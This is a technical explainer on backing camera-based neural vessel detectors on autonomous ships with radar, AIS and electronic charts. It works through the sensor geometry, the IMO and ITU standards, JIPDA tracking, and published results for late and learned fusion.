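# Backing camera-based neural detectors with radar, AIS and electronic charts on autonomous ships

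## What cameras, radar, AIS and charts each tell a ship

Autonomous and partly autonomous ships use neural networks to find vessels, buoys and other objects in camera images. These networks make mistakes, so designers back them with equipment that most large ships already carry: radar, electronic charts, and the automatic identification system (AIS), through which ships broadcast their positions by radio. Each of the four is a channel through which the ship gets information about surrounding objects. Designers hope that when one channel misses an object, another will show it. A builder may also hope to need less evidence about the neural network itself, but that claim needs its own argument.

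Suppose a ferry in coastal waters on a clear day has three objects ahead of it. They are a container ship, a fibreglass motorboat about ten metres long without AIS, and a buoy that marks the edge of the deep water. The ferry is "own ship", the usual maritime term for the ship carrying the sensors. Its four channels provide roughly the following information.

| Object | Camera | Radar | AIS | Chart |
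|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container ship | Box in the image, class "ship", confidence score | Distance, bearing, course, speed | Identity, position, course, speed | Nothing |
| Motorboat | Box, class "boat", perhaps a low score | A weak echo, perhaps course and speed | Nothing | Nothing |
| Buoy | Box, class "buoy", if the training images included buoys | Distance, bearing, a speed near zero | Usually nothing, though some buoys transmit | Position, shape, colour, light |

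Rule 5 of the international collision regulations (the COLREGs), reprinted in the ship insurer Britannia P&I's *Rule 5 Look-out* (2024), requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". The lookout must allow a full appraisal of the situation and the risk of collision.

### The camera detector

A camera detector is a trained neural network that finds objects in an image and gives each one a box, a class and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The format is much the same wherever the camera is. For example, the network in *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026) gives the same three outputs when it searches satellite images for vessels.

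To train a camera-based detector, people draw boxes around the vessels in a collection of images, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights until its boxes roughly match theirs. At sea, the network scores many candidate boxes in every new frame. Software discards those that score below a threshold, and most designs also remove duplicates that overlap on the same object. The detector outputs the remaining boxes with their scores. The scores are useful for ranking the boxes, but a score of 0.8 does not by itself mean an 80% chance that the object is real.

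The detector can make two kinds of error. A missed detection occurs when a channel does not report a real object within its coverage. A false alarm occurs when a channel reports an object that isn't there. Lowering the detector's threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms.

*Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection* (2026) reports a mean precision of 94.95% and a mean recall of 89.68% for a detector used on images of a marina taken from a fixed installation. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, so about five boxes in a hundred were false alarms. Recall is the share of real boats that the detector finds, so it missed about ten in a hundred. Both figures are based on single images, and a boat missed in one frame may well be detected in the next. However, the task was easier than detection from a ferry,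 because all 220 training and test images came from the same marina, whereas the background changes on every ferry crossing.

Wave motion, sun glints and foam caused false detections in *Adaptive Entropy-Driven Sensor Selection* (2026), although its detector was a simpler kind that marks anything moving against the background. *Fusing Monocular RGB Images with AIS Data* (2025) compared several neural detectors on 1,000 hand-labelled images and found moored and partly visible ships harder to detect, because they often lie near quay walls, against a busy background.

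### Marine radar

A marine radar sends out a short pulse of radio energy from a rotating antenna and picks up the echo. The delay gives the distance, so an echo from a container ship five nautical miles away arrives after about 62 microseconds. The antenna's direction at that moment gives the bearing. Waves, rain and electronic noise also put energy into the receiver, so the radar keeps only signals above a threshold. As with the camera detector, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses. A tracker then links the echoes from successive turns of the antenna into a radar track, a running estimate of one object's position and velocity.

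The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, sets minimum ranges at which the ferry's radar should detect each of the three objects in calm, clear conditions. Under its *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Radar Equipment* (2004), radar should detect a ship of more than 5,000 gross tonnage (a measure of enclosed volume) at 11 nautical miles. X-band radar, which works at about 9 GHz and separates small objects well, should detect a typical navigation buoy at 4.6 nautical miles and a ten-metre boat without a radar reflector at 3.4. S-band radar, which works at about 3 GHz and holds up better in bad weather, should detect both at 3.0 nautical miles.

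At those ranges the radar must detect the object in at least eight of ten turns of the antenna, with a false-alarm probability of one in ten thousand. That probability is conventionally the chance of noise crossing the detection threshold in one small patch of the radar picture, so it isn't comparable with the marina detector's five false boxes in a hundred.

Radar may detect a particular motorboat at a longer or shorter range than 3.4 miles. IMO treats the small boat as a target with a reflecting area of 2.5 square metres at X-band, half that of the typical buoy, and lists material, structure and aspect among the factors that change the range. Fibreglass reflects radar much more weakly than steel, so a good part of the motorboat's echo comes from its engine and metal fittings. The standard also requires a radar to separate two objects at the same distance if they lie 2.5 degrees apart, which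 is about 240 metres at three nautical miles. A radar that only just met this requirement could show the boat and the buoy as a single echo if they were less than that distance apart.

Tracking takes more time. Once the tracker has acquired a target, the IMO standard allows it one minute to present the trend of the target's motion and three minutes to present a prediction. If the ferry and the motorboat close at 30 knots, they cover 3.4 miles in just under seven minutes, so the prediction may arrive with less than four minutes left. The standard requires automatic acquisition only on ships of 10,000 gross tonnage and upwards. On a smaller ferry with minimum equipment and nobody at the screen, the radar may never track an echo, because a person has to select it first.

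The finished radar track contains distance, bearing, course, speed, and the predicted distance and time of closest approach. It doesn't include the object's class, so a slow motorboat and a buoy in a current can look much alike.

### AIS

An AIS unit on the container ship takes position, course and speed from the ship's own instruments, adds an identity number, and broadcasts them over VHF radio in a message called an AIS report. The position usually comes from GNSS (satellite positioning systems such as GPS). The ferry's receiver decodes the report and plots it.

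The ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, sets AIS reporting intervals in its standard *Technical characteristics for VHF automatic identification system using time division multiple access* (2026). A large ship under way on a steady course sends its position every 10 seconds at up to 14 knots, every 6 seconds between 14 and 23 knots, and every 2 seconds above that. At anchor, it normally reports every 3 minutes. Smaller craft mostly use simpler Class B equipment, which reports every 30 seconds at moderate speeds. A boat doing 12 knots travels about 185 metres between these reports.

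According to the IMO's *AIS transponders*, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) requires AIS on all ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on other voyages, and passenger ships of any size, though a flag State may exempt certain ships. Crews must keep the equipment running at all times, except where international agreements or rules protect navigational information. The container ship and the ferry must therefore carry AIS, but the motorboat need not. Small commercial vessels and cruising yachts are not required to carry it, according to *Automatic identification system (AIS)* from the RYA, the British boating association.

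In May 2026 the IMO's safety committee adopted an amendment to the equipment rule that will let ships carry the newer VHF data exchange system (VDES) instead of AIS. The same session also produced a code for autonomous ships. The IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the date the amendment enters into force, unless enough governments object before July 2027. This changes little for the ferry's perception system, since AIS is one of the four components of VDES and the container ship will go on sending the same kind of report. The tonnage limits do not change, so the motorboat will still send no reports.

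An AIS target shows what another ship has reported about itself, not what the ferry has measured, although it appears on the same display as radar tracks. If the other ship's GNSS receiver is wrong or someone has entered the wrong identity, the ferry receives the error. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes AIS as self-reporting and lists radio interference, false signals and vessels that switch their equipment off among its weaknesses. *Sensors and AI Techniques for Situational Awareness in Autonomous Ships* (Thombre, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) classes AIS as auxiliary data, alongside external archives and apart from the sensors. The IMO radar standard also separates "detected and reported hazards", and it requires the display to make clear whether a target's data come from radar or from AIS.

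### The electronic chart

The electronic navigational chart (ENC) is the official digital chart, a database of features such as coastline, depths, wrecks, lights and buoys, each with a position and attributes. The entry for the buoy ahead of the ferry gives where it should lie, its shape and colour, and the rhythm of its light. Software on the ferry looks up the features near the ferry's position and works out where they should appear.

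Surveyors and chart-makers compiled the chart earlier, so it does not show the container ship or the motorboat, or whether the buoy has changed since. Buoys drag their anchors and lose their lights often enough that the ITU standard provides for it. A buoy with an AIS transmitter normally reports every three minutes, but may report more often when it is off position or its light has failed. If the buoy has no transmitter, the ferry can detect that it has moved only by locating it with camera or radar.

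### Complementary, redundant and diverse channels

How much a second channel backs up the first depends on how the two are related, so having four channels doesn't mean having four chances of noticing the motorboat. Engineers use three terms for these relations.

Complementary channels measure different quantities, so together they provide more information than either does alone. For a buoy, the camera supplies the class and colour, and the radar supplies the distance. If the camera fails, the radar cannot supply the colour.

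Two channels are redundant when both can provide the same information, so that one can check or replace the other. Radar and AIS can both give a container ship's position, for example, but only AIS can give its name. Redundancy therefore depends on the question and the object as well as the channels, and the same pair can be redundant for one question and complementary for another. A camera and radar are complementary when the camera identifies a buoy and the radar measures its distance, but they are redundant if the ship only needs to detect that something is there.

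Diverse channels are redundant channels that a designer has chosen to work on different principles, so that they fail for different reasons. Radar and AIS are diverse channels for detecting the container ship. Its steel hull returns a radar echo even if the crew has switched off the AIS transmitter, and its AIS message arrives even if the radar's clutter settings have suppressed the echo. Two identical cameras side by side, feeding copies of one network, are redundant but hardly diverse. If one lens breaks, the other camera still works, but the same low sun dazzles both, and both copies of the network may miss a type of boat that was absent from the training images.

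The motorboat has no transmitter, so it lies outside AIS coverage, and its absence from AIS does not count as a miss. The chart does not cover moving vessels, so only the camera and the radar can detect the boat. They are redundant for this purpose, and also diverse, but if the radar misses the boat, nothing backs the camera. The container ship has the most backing of the three objects, although it is the easiest to see, and the motorboat, which is hard for the camera to detect, has the least.

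### Why the neural detector needs backing

Every channel fails sometimes, but the camera detector's failures are hard to predict from its design. A radar engineer who knows the transmitted power, the antenna height and a boat's reflecting area can calculate roughly where the echo will fall below the detection threshold, which is why the IMO can publish a table of ranges and hold manufacturers to it. No comparable calculation exists for a neural network. Its behaviour comes from millions of weights fitted to examples, and no one can tell from reading the weights or the network's layout which boats it will miss.

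*Aerial Maritime Vessel Detection and Identification* (2025) gives two small examples of how camera-based detectors fail, both from a drone searching for boats. In the first, a detector trained on pictures taken from other boats sometimes missed boats seen from the air, and was less confident about those it found. Adding aerial pictures to the training data made detection more consistent. The weakness came from the training data and was not visible in the network's design. In the second, a network trained to tell one particular boat from all others worked well in favourable conditions but often picked out the wrong boat. The paper's explanation, a hypothesis offered after the failure, is that the boats were too small in the image for the network to learn the difference. Neither result measures how well a ferry's forward camera would work, but testing a ferry's detector would likewise reveal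 only some of its weaknesses, and nobody could list the rest.

Liu and colleagues attribute the camera's popularity to its favourable ratio of performance to cost and its easy installation, and they list haze, rain, snow and darkness as reasons to add other sensors. A second sensor is also useful when the camera is working. According to Thombre and colleagues, an autonomous ship's perception system has two jobs, to understand the surroundings and to monitor the integrity of the sensors themselves. A camera detector outputs no box both when it misses a motorboat and when the water is empty. A radar track at that bearing lets the ship distinguish the two cases.

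## Camera bearing and radar range

A camera shows the direction of a motorboat very precisely but its distance only roughly. Marine radar measures distance well and direction less well. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Radar and Camera Fusion for Object Detection and Tracking*, rate the camera excellent in angular resolution and fair in range, and radar excellent in range and poor in angular resolution, although their survey mostly concerns the short-range radars used in cars. The two sensors can therefore locate a boat better together than either can alone, but they are much less useful for checking each other.

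### Range from a single image

Suppose the ferry's camera stands h = 20 m above the water and its image is 3,840 pixels wide, covering 60 degrees. Its focal length in pixels is then f = 1,920 / tan 30° ≈ 3,325. On a flat sea, the line of sight to the motorboat's waterline drops by h over the distance d. The waterline therefore appears y pixels below the horizon, where y/f = h/d. Rearranging gives the range:

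d = hf / y

Here hf is 66,500, so a boat at 2 km appears 33 pixels below the horizon and a boat at 5 km appears only 13 pixels below it. All the water beyond 5 km appears within those 13 rows. Differentiating the formula gives a range error of about d²/(hf) for each pixel of error in y, so doubling the distance quadruples the error.

| True distance | Pixels below horizon | Range error per pixel | Computed range if pitch is wrong by 0.1° | Sideways error per pixel |
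|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 67 | 15 m | 0.92 to 1.10 km | 0.3 m |
| 2 km | 33 | 60 m | 1.7 to 2.4 km | 0.6 m |
| 5 km | 13 | 376 m | 3.5 to 8.9 km | 1.5 m |

The pitch column applies when haze or darkness hides the horizon and software has to estimate its position from a motion sensor. An error of 0.1 degrees then shifts the estimated horizon by 5.8 pixels, which is nearly half of y at 5 km. When the horizon is visible, pitching moves the boat and the horizon together in the image, so y barely changes.

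Even when the horizon is visible, software must correct its position for the Earth's curvature, because the formula assumes a flat sea. From 20 m up, the visible horizon lies about 8 pixels lower than the formula requires. Without the correction, the software would place a boat 5 km away at about 10 km.

A higher camera or a longer lens reduces the error, though doubling the focal length narrows the view from 60 degrees to 32. Better calibration doesn't stop the error from growing with distance, and *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2021), a survey of road cameras, finds the same quadratic growth even with perfect calibration. Many ship cameras will have larger errors than the example. In *NavEYE*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a camera 12.5 m above the water, with 1,920 pixels across about 63 degrees. By the same formula, a one-pixel error changes its range estimate by about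 200 m at 2 km.

Kiefer, Quan and Zell (2025), in *Approximate Supervised Object Distance Estimation on Unmanned Surface Vehicles*, measured range errors on 1,000 images taken from rented boats on the US east coast. Calculating distance geometrically from measured pitch and roll gave an average error of 35.2 m, and 40% of the results were outliers. Their detector, trained to output a distance with each bounding box, had an average error of 14.9 m, with 12% outliers. In a separate breakdown by distance, the detector's error rose from 18 m within the first 100 m to 75 m between 400 and 500 m for boats, and from 15 m to 129 m for buoys. All of these errors exceed the 14.9 m average, so the two tests must have used different objects or different averaging, and their figures aren't directly comparable.

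The reference distances have errors too. Kiefer and colleagues calculated them from the boat's GPS position and the charted positions of objects such as buoys. *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* (2025) used much the same method for a public challenge with about 3,000 training samples. A buoy swings on its chain around its charted position, so some of a 15 m error may come from the buoy's movement.

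### Bearing from camera and radar

A horizontal error of one pixel near the image centre shifts the bearing by 1/3,325 of a radian, or 0.017 degrees. At 5 km, this moves the estimated position 1.5 m sideways, while a vertical error of one pixel changes the estimated range by 376 m. The range error is larger by a factor of d/h, the distance divided by the camera height, because the camera views the sea surface at a very shallow angle.

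In practice, camera bearings are less accurate than one pixel. *Vessel bearing estimation using visible and thermal imaging* compared camera bearings from a Baltic cruise ferry with AIS and found a root-mean-square error of 0.17 degrees, ten times the angle one pixel covers. Some of the difference may come from AIS, because 0.17 degrees is only 3 m at 1 km, and another ship's AIS antenna can easily be that far from the middle of its bounding box.

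Radar measures range by timing echoes, so its range precision doesn't fall sharply at long range as a camera's does. In their survey of navigation in restricted visibility, Liu and colleagues give X-band radar a range resolution of 1 to 15 m and an angular resolution of 0.5 to 1 degree, compared with 10 to 30 m and 1 to 2.3 degrees for S-band. A beam 1 degree wide spans 35 m at 2 km and 87 m at 5 km.

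Beamwidth largely determines whether two boats at the same distance produce one echo or two, but radar can measure a single boat's bearing more finely than that. As the antenna turns, the radar receives a run of echoes from the boat, strongest when the beam points straight at it. The middle of that run gives the bearing to a fraction of the beamwidth, and a tracker can average over several turns. The IMO radar standard also has separate requirements for the two, 2.5 degrees for separating targets and 1 degree for bearing accuracy. A fair comparison is therefore between 0.17 degrees for the camera and perhaps half a degree for radar, rather than between 0.017 and 1.

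Seen from above, the regions in which each sensor places a boat look like this (not to scale):

```
              +---+
              |   |
              | C |   C = camera only
              |   |
   +----------+---+----------+
   |    R     | X |    R     |   R = radar only
   +----------+---+----------+   X = both
              |   |
              | C |
              |   |
              +---+

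             own ship
```

This example uses a camera error of 376 m in range and 15 m sideways at 5 km. It assumes a radar error of 30 m in range and 44 m sideways, which is half the width of a one-degree beam. If the errors are independent, the best weighted average of two estimates with typical errors a and b has an error of 1/√(1/a² + 1/b²). The combined position then has an error of 29.9 m in range and 14 m sideways, so adding the camera to the radar reduces the sideways error by about two thirds but the range error by only about 10 cm.

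### Calibration between camera and radar

The two regions overlap in the right place only if the sensors are calibrated. Calibration determines the camera's focal length and lens distortion, its position and angle relative to the radar antenna, and the time difference between the camera and radar data.

A half-degree error in the angle between camera and radar shifts a boat's apparent position by 44 m at 5 km. If the camera is 15 m to one side of the antenna, the uncorrected bearings from the two sensors differ by 1.7 degrees at 500 m but only 0.17 degrees at 5 km. Delays between the sensors matter most when the ship is turning. If the antenna takes 2.5 seconds to rotate, the radar picture can be 2.5 seconds behind the camera. On a ship turning at half a degree per second, the boat will move 1.25 degrees across the image in that time.

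*3D Radar and Camera Co-Calibration* (Cheng, Sengupta and Cao, 2023) calibrates the two sensors on land with a corner reflector, which sends radar energy straight back. The reflector sits on the ground while both sensors record it repeatedly. The method pairs the reflector's radar positions with its pixels by timestamp, then solves for the camera position and angle that best fit all the pairs. *A Continuous-Time Approach for 3D Radar-to-Camera Extrinsic Calibration* (2021) needs no reflector and uses the platform's movement instead. According to the paper, imprecise radar measurements with many outliers can spoil a calibration. Both methods use radars that measure height. Ordinary marine radar doesn't, so a ferry has to get the camera's pitch and roll from the horizon or a motion sensor, and can use radar echoes from isolated buoys to align the bearings.

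The marina system in *Adaptive Entropy-Driven Sensor Selection* needed only one spatial calibration because its camera and lidar (a laser range sensor) were fixed on land. On a ship, pitching and long-term vibration cause a fixed calibration to drift, according to the restricted-visibility survey by Liu and colleagues. Some later methods therefore adjust the alignment during operation, using objects that both sensors detect.

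If software tunes the camera's pitch until its ranges match the radar's, their later agreement is partly a result of that tuning. A constant error in radar range would pass into the camera's ranges, so comparing the two would not reveal it. Comparing bearings would also miss an error in the ship's own heading, because it shifts both bearings by the same amount.

### Improving a position and checking it

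At 5 km, the fused position consists almost entirely of the camera's bearing and the radar's range. It is better than either sensor's own position, but combining the two measurements does not check either one. Checking one sensor against the other requires comparing the radar's range with the camera's rough range, and the camera's bearing with the radar's rough bearing.

The same figures show how weak these tests are. At 5 km, two range estimates with errors of 376 m and 30 m typically differ by √(376² + 30²), or about 377 m, when nothing is wrong. With the alarm threshold set at three times that to keep false alarms rare, an alarm becomes likely only if the radar range is wrong by more than a kilometre. At 2 km, an error of about 200 m is enough. For sideways errors at 5 km, the threshold is about 140 m. In each direction, the less precise sensor limits the check, even when the other sensor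 makes the fused position precise.

A system that matches camera and radar detections by bearing alone can mistake two boats for one. Suppose a fibreglass motorboat is 2 km ahead of the ferry and a steel fishing boat is directly behind it, 5 km from the ferry. The camera detects the motorboat, which hides the fishing boat. The radar misses the motorboat's weak echo and tracks the fishing boat. Because the bearings are almost identical, the system reports one boat at 5 km, apparently confirmed by both sensors. This agreement hides the fact that each sensor has missed a boat. If the motorboat is closing at 30 knots, it will reach the ferry in a little over two minutes, not the five that the fused distance suggests.

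The camera's rough range makes this error easy to detect, because the motorboat's waterline is 33 pixels below the horizon and the waterline of a boat at the radar range would be 13 pixels below it. The two positions remain easy to distinguish even with a pitch error of 0.1 degrees. If the boats are at 2.0 and 2.3 km, the difference shrinks to about 4 pixels, which is usable only with a clear horizon. At 5.0 and 5.5 km, it is about one pixel, which makes the check practically useless.

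The NavEYE experiment by Liu and colleagues tested how much such a rough range helps on a ship off Zhoushan, China. They hand-labelled 5,541 correct pairs of camera boxes and targets from radar and AIS, then tested data association, which means deciding which detections belong to the same object. Matching by bearing alone got 32% of the pairs right. Adding the waterline's height in the image as a crude measure of distance raised this to 83%. In narrow channels, where ships often line up, the share rose from 13% to 75%. The researchers weighted bearing and distance separately for each type of water, so accuracy could be lower in unfamiliar water.

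### Measured gains in position

*GaussianFusion++*, Bosma's 2025 thesis at Delft University of Technology, compares four neural networks that combine camera images with marine radar. The data came from a 7.9 m boat in and around the Pohang canal in South Korea. Bosma kept 52 of the 258 pairs of camera and radar images for testing.

Each network detects an object in the image, estimates its distance, and then looks for radar echoes in a wedge around that estimate. The simplest network uses the echo nearest the camera. For objects more than 250 m away, its average position error was 93 m. A second network averages all the echoes in the wedge, giving more weight to those near the camera's estimate, and had an error of 77 m. Bosma then made the wedge grow with the square of the estimated distance, to match how the camera's range error grows. This reduced the two networks' errors to 76 m and 71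 m. The same change reduced the error of a third network, which learns how to combine the echoes, from 76 m to 50 m, although a slightly larger fixed wedge had already reduced it to 57 m. Repeated training runs of the same network sometimes varied by more than 10 m at these distances, so the smaller differences mean little.

These figures compare ways of using radar and do not show how much radar adds to a camera. They also lack an independent reference at long range. The boat's lidar reached only 120 m, and beyond that Bosma took the "true" positions from the same radar images that the networks received as input, so an error in the radar would not appear in the results. The wedge can stop the system from giving the motorboat the fishing boat's distance, but it weakens the cross-check because it discards any echo that would show that a camera estimate was badly wrong.

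In road tests, *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) found that a tracker combining radar and camera detections missed fewer objects than either sensor alone, and that radar made its positions more precise. But when the two sensors placed the same object differently, the tracker could create a false extra track.

NavEYE's position test used a better reference, a GPS logger aboard another ship with an error of about 3 to 5 m. The root-mean-square position error was 215 for radar alone, 87 for AIS alone and 70 for the two combined, presumably in metres. The camera did not contribute to this improvement. If the unit is metres, the radar error is also much larger than the 30 m range error and 44 m sideways error assumed above, so a designer would need to measure the installed radar's errors before relying on the fused position or the check.

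## Combining finished tracks or fusing sensor data in one network

A ship can check its camera against its radar only if it has a separate result from each, which depends on the stage of processing at which the data are combined. In late fusion, each channel produces its own detections or tracks, and software then combines them. In learned fusion, one neural network takes in data from several sensors and produces a single set of detections.

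```
Late fusion
  camera -> detector  -> boxes  --+
                                  +--> matching --> tracks
  radar  -> threshold -> echoes --+

Learned fusion
  camera -> encoder -> features --+
                                  +--> shared layers --> detections
  radar  -> encoder -> features --+
```

Bosma distinguishes three levels at which sensor data can be combined: raw data, features (the numbers a network computes from raw data) and finished decisions. Combining decisions is the easiest to interpret, but it prevents the system from learning patterns that appear only when the sensors are viewed together. Many designs fall between these levels, including Bosma's wedge search. The most elaborate of those networks also attaches radar values to the image at the input.

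### Late fusion step by step

Joint integrated probabilistic data association (JIPDA) is a common tracking method for late fusion. *Heterogeneous multi-sensor tracking for an autonomous surface vehicle in a littoral environment* (2022) used a multi-sensor version on the research ferry milliAmpere. Whenever a sensor delivers new detections, the tracker predicts where each object should be, rules out implausible matches, weighs the rest and corrects the predicted positions.

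Suppose our ferry is tracking the motorboat and the buoy, both about 3 km ahead, and its tracker predicts that the buoy will be 120 m to the right of the boat. For simplicity, we use only sideways position, measured from the motorboat's predicted position. The prediction and the radar measurement each have a typical error of 28 m, so they typically differ by σ = 40 m.

The tracker first applies a gate, which accepts a measurement for a track only if

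d = √((z − ẑ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − ẑ)) ≤ g

Here z is the measurement, ẑ is the measurement the tracker predicted, and S is the covariance matrix of the difference between them. With one coordinate, d is the difference divided by σ. A gate of g = 3 therefore accepts echoes up to 120 m from the prediction.

On the next turn of the antenna, the radar picks up echo 1 at 50 m and echo 2 at 130 m. Echo 1 lies inside both gates. Echo 2 lies just outside the motorboat's gate, so it can only be the buoy or a false echo.

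The tracker then lists every joint explanation of the two echoes. *Pedestrian Tracking by Probabilistic Data Association and Correspondence Embeddings* (2019), which applies JIPDA to people, matches each object to at most one detection and each detection to at most one object. An explanation's weight is the product of one factor per track: P_D × N / λ for a track with an echo, and 1 − P_D for a track without one. P_D is the probability that the radar detects the object, N is the bell-curve density for the echo's distance from the prediction, and λ is the density of false echoes.

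The example assumes one false echo per kilometre and a detection probability P_D of 0.8, based on the IMO's figure of detection on eight of every ten antenna turns. JIPDA also multiplies P_D by the track's existence probability, which is the tracker's estimate of how likely the track is to correspond to a real object. In this example it is 1.

| Motorboat's echo | Buoy's echo | Weight | Probability |
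|---|---|---|---|
| Echo 1 | Echo 2 | 28.3 | 91% |
| None | Echo 2 | 1.5 | 5% |
| Echo 1 | None | 0.7 | 2% |
| None | Echo 1 | 0.3 | 1% |
| None | None | 0.04 | 0.1% |

The rows in which echo 1 belongs to the motorboat add up to 94%. The tracker multiplies the 50 m difference between the boat's predicted position and the echo by this 94% and by a gain that depends on how reliable the prediction and the measurement are. With equal errors the gain is one half, so the tracker moves the boat's position about 23 m towards the echo.

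If the radar misses echo 2, the same calculation assigns echo 1 to the motorboat with 65% probability and to the buoy with 31%. Both tracks then move towards echo 1, and the distance between them shrinks from 120 m to 93 m. *Co-Designing Statistical MIMO Radar and In-band Full-Duplex Multi-User MIMO Communications* (2024) describes this weakness in JPDA, the older method that JIPDA extends. JPDA averages over similarly likely explanations, so it performs worse when objects are close together. Camera boxes can help because a bearing error of 0.17 degrees is only about 9 m at 3 km, so two boxes would separate the tracks again.

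The tracker also needs a model of what each sensor can detect. *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup* (2026) gives its lidar a detection probability of 0.95 within 50 m, 0.2 from 50 to 80 m, and zero beyond that. A missing lidar detection therefore multiplies the weight for a real object by 0.05 at 30 m, by 0.8 at 60 m and by 1 at 100 m. A tracker with one constant detection probability would reduce the weight by the same factor at every distance, even where the lidar cannot detect anything. *Maritime object tracking from a commercial vessel* (2025) estimates whether each type of sensor can currently detect each object, so that a track can survive when one type cannot.

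In late fusion, the tracker never receives echoes below the radar's detection threshold, and no association method can recover them. *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System* (2025) ran JIPDA on coastal radar data at two thresholds. Lowering the threshold cut the error score for missed vessels from 477 to 240 but raised the score for false targets from 250 to 467. The best argument for merging the data earlier is that a faint echo and a faint shape in the image might together be convincing, but late fusion can't combine them if the radar and camera detectors have already discarded them.

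### NavEYE

NavEYE, the system that Liu and colleagues tested off Zhoushan, also uses late fusion, but it makes firm one-to-one matches instead of averaging. It first matches AIS reports to radar targets. The gate has the same form as above, with g = 3, and compares latitude, longitude, speed and course. An assignment algorithm then chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total distance. The system merges each AIS–radar pair into one position, then matches these positions to camera boxes.

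The AIS–radar test used 75,781 hand-labelled pairs. Of the links NavEYE made, 83% were right, and it found 80% of the true ones. JPDA found 84% of the true links, but only 58% of the links it made were right. In ports and anchorages, 82% of NavEYE's links were right, compared with 51% of JPDA's. JPDA produces weights rather than firm links, so part of this difference may come from how the researchers converted the weights into links. Much of NavEYE's precision came from comparing motion, since only 63% of its links were right when it used position alone.

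Grey relational analysis, an older similarity method, almost matched NavEYE overall, with 82% of links right. But it got 82% right in two of the three types of water and 60% in ports, which can't average to 82% unless almost none of the data came from ports. The port figures, 82% for NavEYE and 60% for the older method, are probably the better comparison.

NavEYE's weighting of positions has a similar problem. Each source gets a weight that falls as its error variance grows, and radar's variance grows with distance. With the constants Liu and colleagues published, radar's share of the fused position never exceeds about 0.01%. The fused position would then be almost identical to the AIS position, yet its measured error was clearly lower, so some of the published constants must be wrong. An engineer can find such a fault in late fusion by putting numbers into a formula, but finding one in the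 weights of a neural network is much harder.

### Inside a learned fusion network

*Multimodal and Multiview Deep Fusion for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Dagdilelis, Grigoriadis and Galeazzi, 2025) describes a network built at the Technical University of Denmark that combines data from colour cameras, thermal cameras and lidar into a map of the water around a tugboat. The network does not use radar, but a radar–camera network can have the same parts, with radar in place of lidar.

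Each sensor's data first pass through an encoder, a network that turns raw data into a grid of features. The Danish camera encoder shrinks each image to 480 by 224 pixels and produces grids of up to 60 by 28 cells, with 128 numbers per cell. One cell covers about 1.6 degrees of the colour camera's view, or 8 m at a distance of 300 m. At 5 km it would cover 137 m, so a motorboat would fill only a small fraction of it.

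The features then have to meet in a common view. Lidar points and radar echoes already have a place on a map, but an image feature has only a direction. Some networks estimate a distance for each pixel. The Danish network instead divides the map into 625 squares and uses cross-attention, which calculates for each square how relevant every sensor feature is:

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q describes the map squares, K describes the sensor features and the directions they came from, V holds the features, and d is the number of components in each Q or K vector. The softmax turns the relevance scores into positive weights that sum to 1, so each square receives a weighted average of features from all the sensors. Training determines the weights, so the network can compensate for some calibration error, but no formula links a particular waterline to a particular distance.

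In this design the same step also fuses the sensors. Simpler networks stack the features from each sensor or add them together. A detection head then converts the fused features into results, which in this design are five maps showing boats, buoys, water, shoreline and land. The maps cover 600 by 600 m in cells of 3 m.

Training compares these maps with labelled ones and adjusts all the weights to reduce a loss. Dagdilelis and colleagues used focal loss, whose basic form for one cell is

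loss = −(1 − p)^γ ln p

where p is the probability the network gave to the right answer. A small boat may fill 3 of the map's 40,000 cells. If the network gives p = 0.99 to every water cell and 0.1 to the boat cells, an ordinary loss (γ = 0) totals about 400 for the water and 7 for the boat. With the common choice of γ = 2, the totals are 0.04 and 5.6, so training concentrates on the boat.

The labels for buoys, shoreline and land came from charts, and those for moving boats came from the tug's marine radar. People reviewed the radar echoes over water and used camera images to reject false ones. A fibreglass boat that returned no echo would therefore get no label, and training would push the network to report empty water there. The paper suggests using the finished map to diagnose faults in the marine radar, but the map could also miss objects that return no echo.

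### Measured results

Dagdilelis and colleagues recorded six hours of daytime data at Limfjorden in Denmark. They scored each class by dividing the area where the predicted and labelled maps overlap by the total area that either map marks.

| Inputs | Boat | Buoy | Water | Shoreline | Land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour cameras | 11% | 30% | 70% | 22% | 92% |
| Plus thermal cameras | 13% | 32% | 78% | 23% | 93% |
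| Plus lidar | 15% | 34% | 80% | 26% | 95% |
| Plus earlier moments, aligned | 17% | 37% | 91% | 31% | 96% |

Each added sensor improved every score, though by only two points for boats, and the paper does not report how much scores varied between training runs. The boat score of 17% measures overlap with the labels, not the share of boats found. If a label is one cell wide and the prediction lies one cell to the side, the overlap is zero even though the network found the boat. Still, the score is too low to support relying on the network for small craft. The map also reaches only 300 m in each direction, which a motorboat closing at 30 knots covers in under 20 seconds.

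In *USVTrack*, Yao, Guan and colleagues (2025) collected a larger dataset on rivers, lakes and canals, with 68,822 camera frames and readings from a short-range radar that also measures height. They trained nine camera-only detectors and three radar–camera networks. The best camera-only detector reached a mean average precision (a score that combines precision and recall across thresholds) of 92.0, compared with 87.1 for the best fused network.

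The result shows that a better camera detector can improve detection more than adding radar to a weaker one, at least on waterways where the radar reaches only 200 m. It doesn't show that radar made detection worse, because the fused networks used different and mostly older designs, and they beat several of the camera-only detectors. Measuring radar's contribution would require testing the same network with and without it.

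Yao and colleagues made a fairer comparison for tracking. They added radar to four camera trackers, at the step that matches low-confidence boxes to existing tracks, and all four improved. The best tracker's combined score for detection and association rose from 47.2 to 48.3, and its identity switches, where a track jumps to another boat, fell from 207 to 186. But new tracks start only from detections with a confidence score, which the radar clusters lack, so radar can help follow a boat the camera has detected but apparently can't add one the camera missed.

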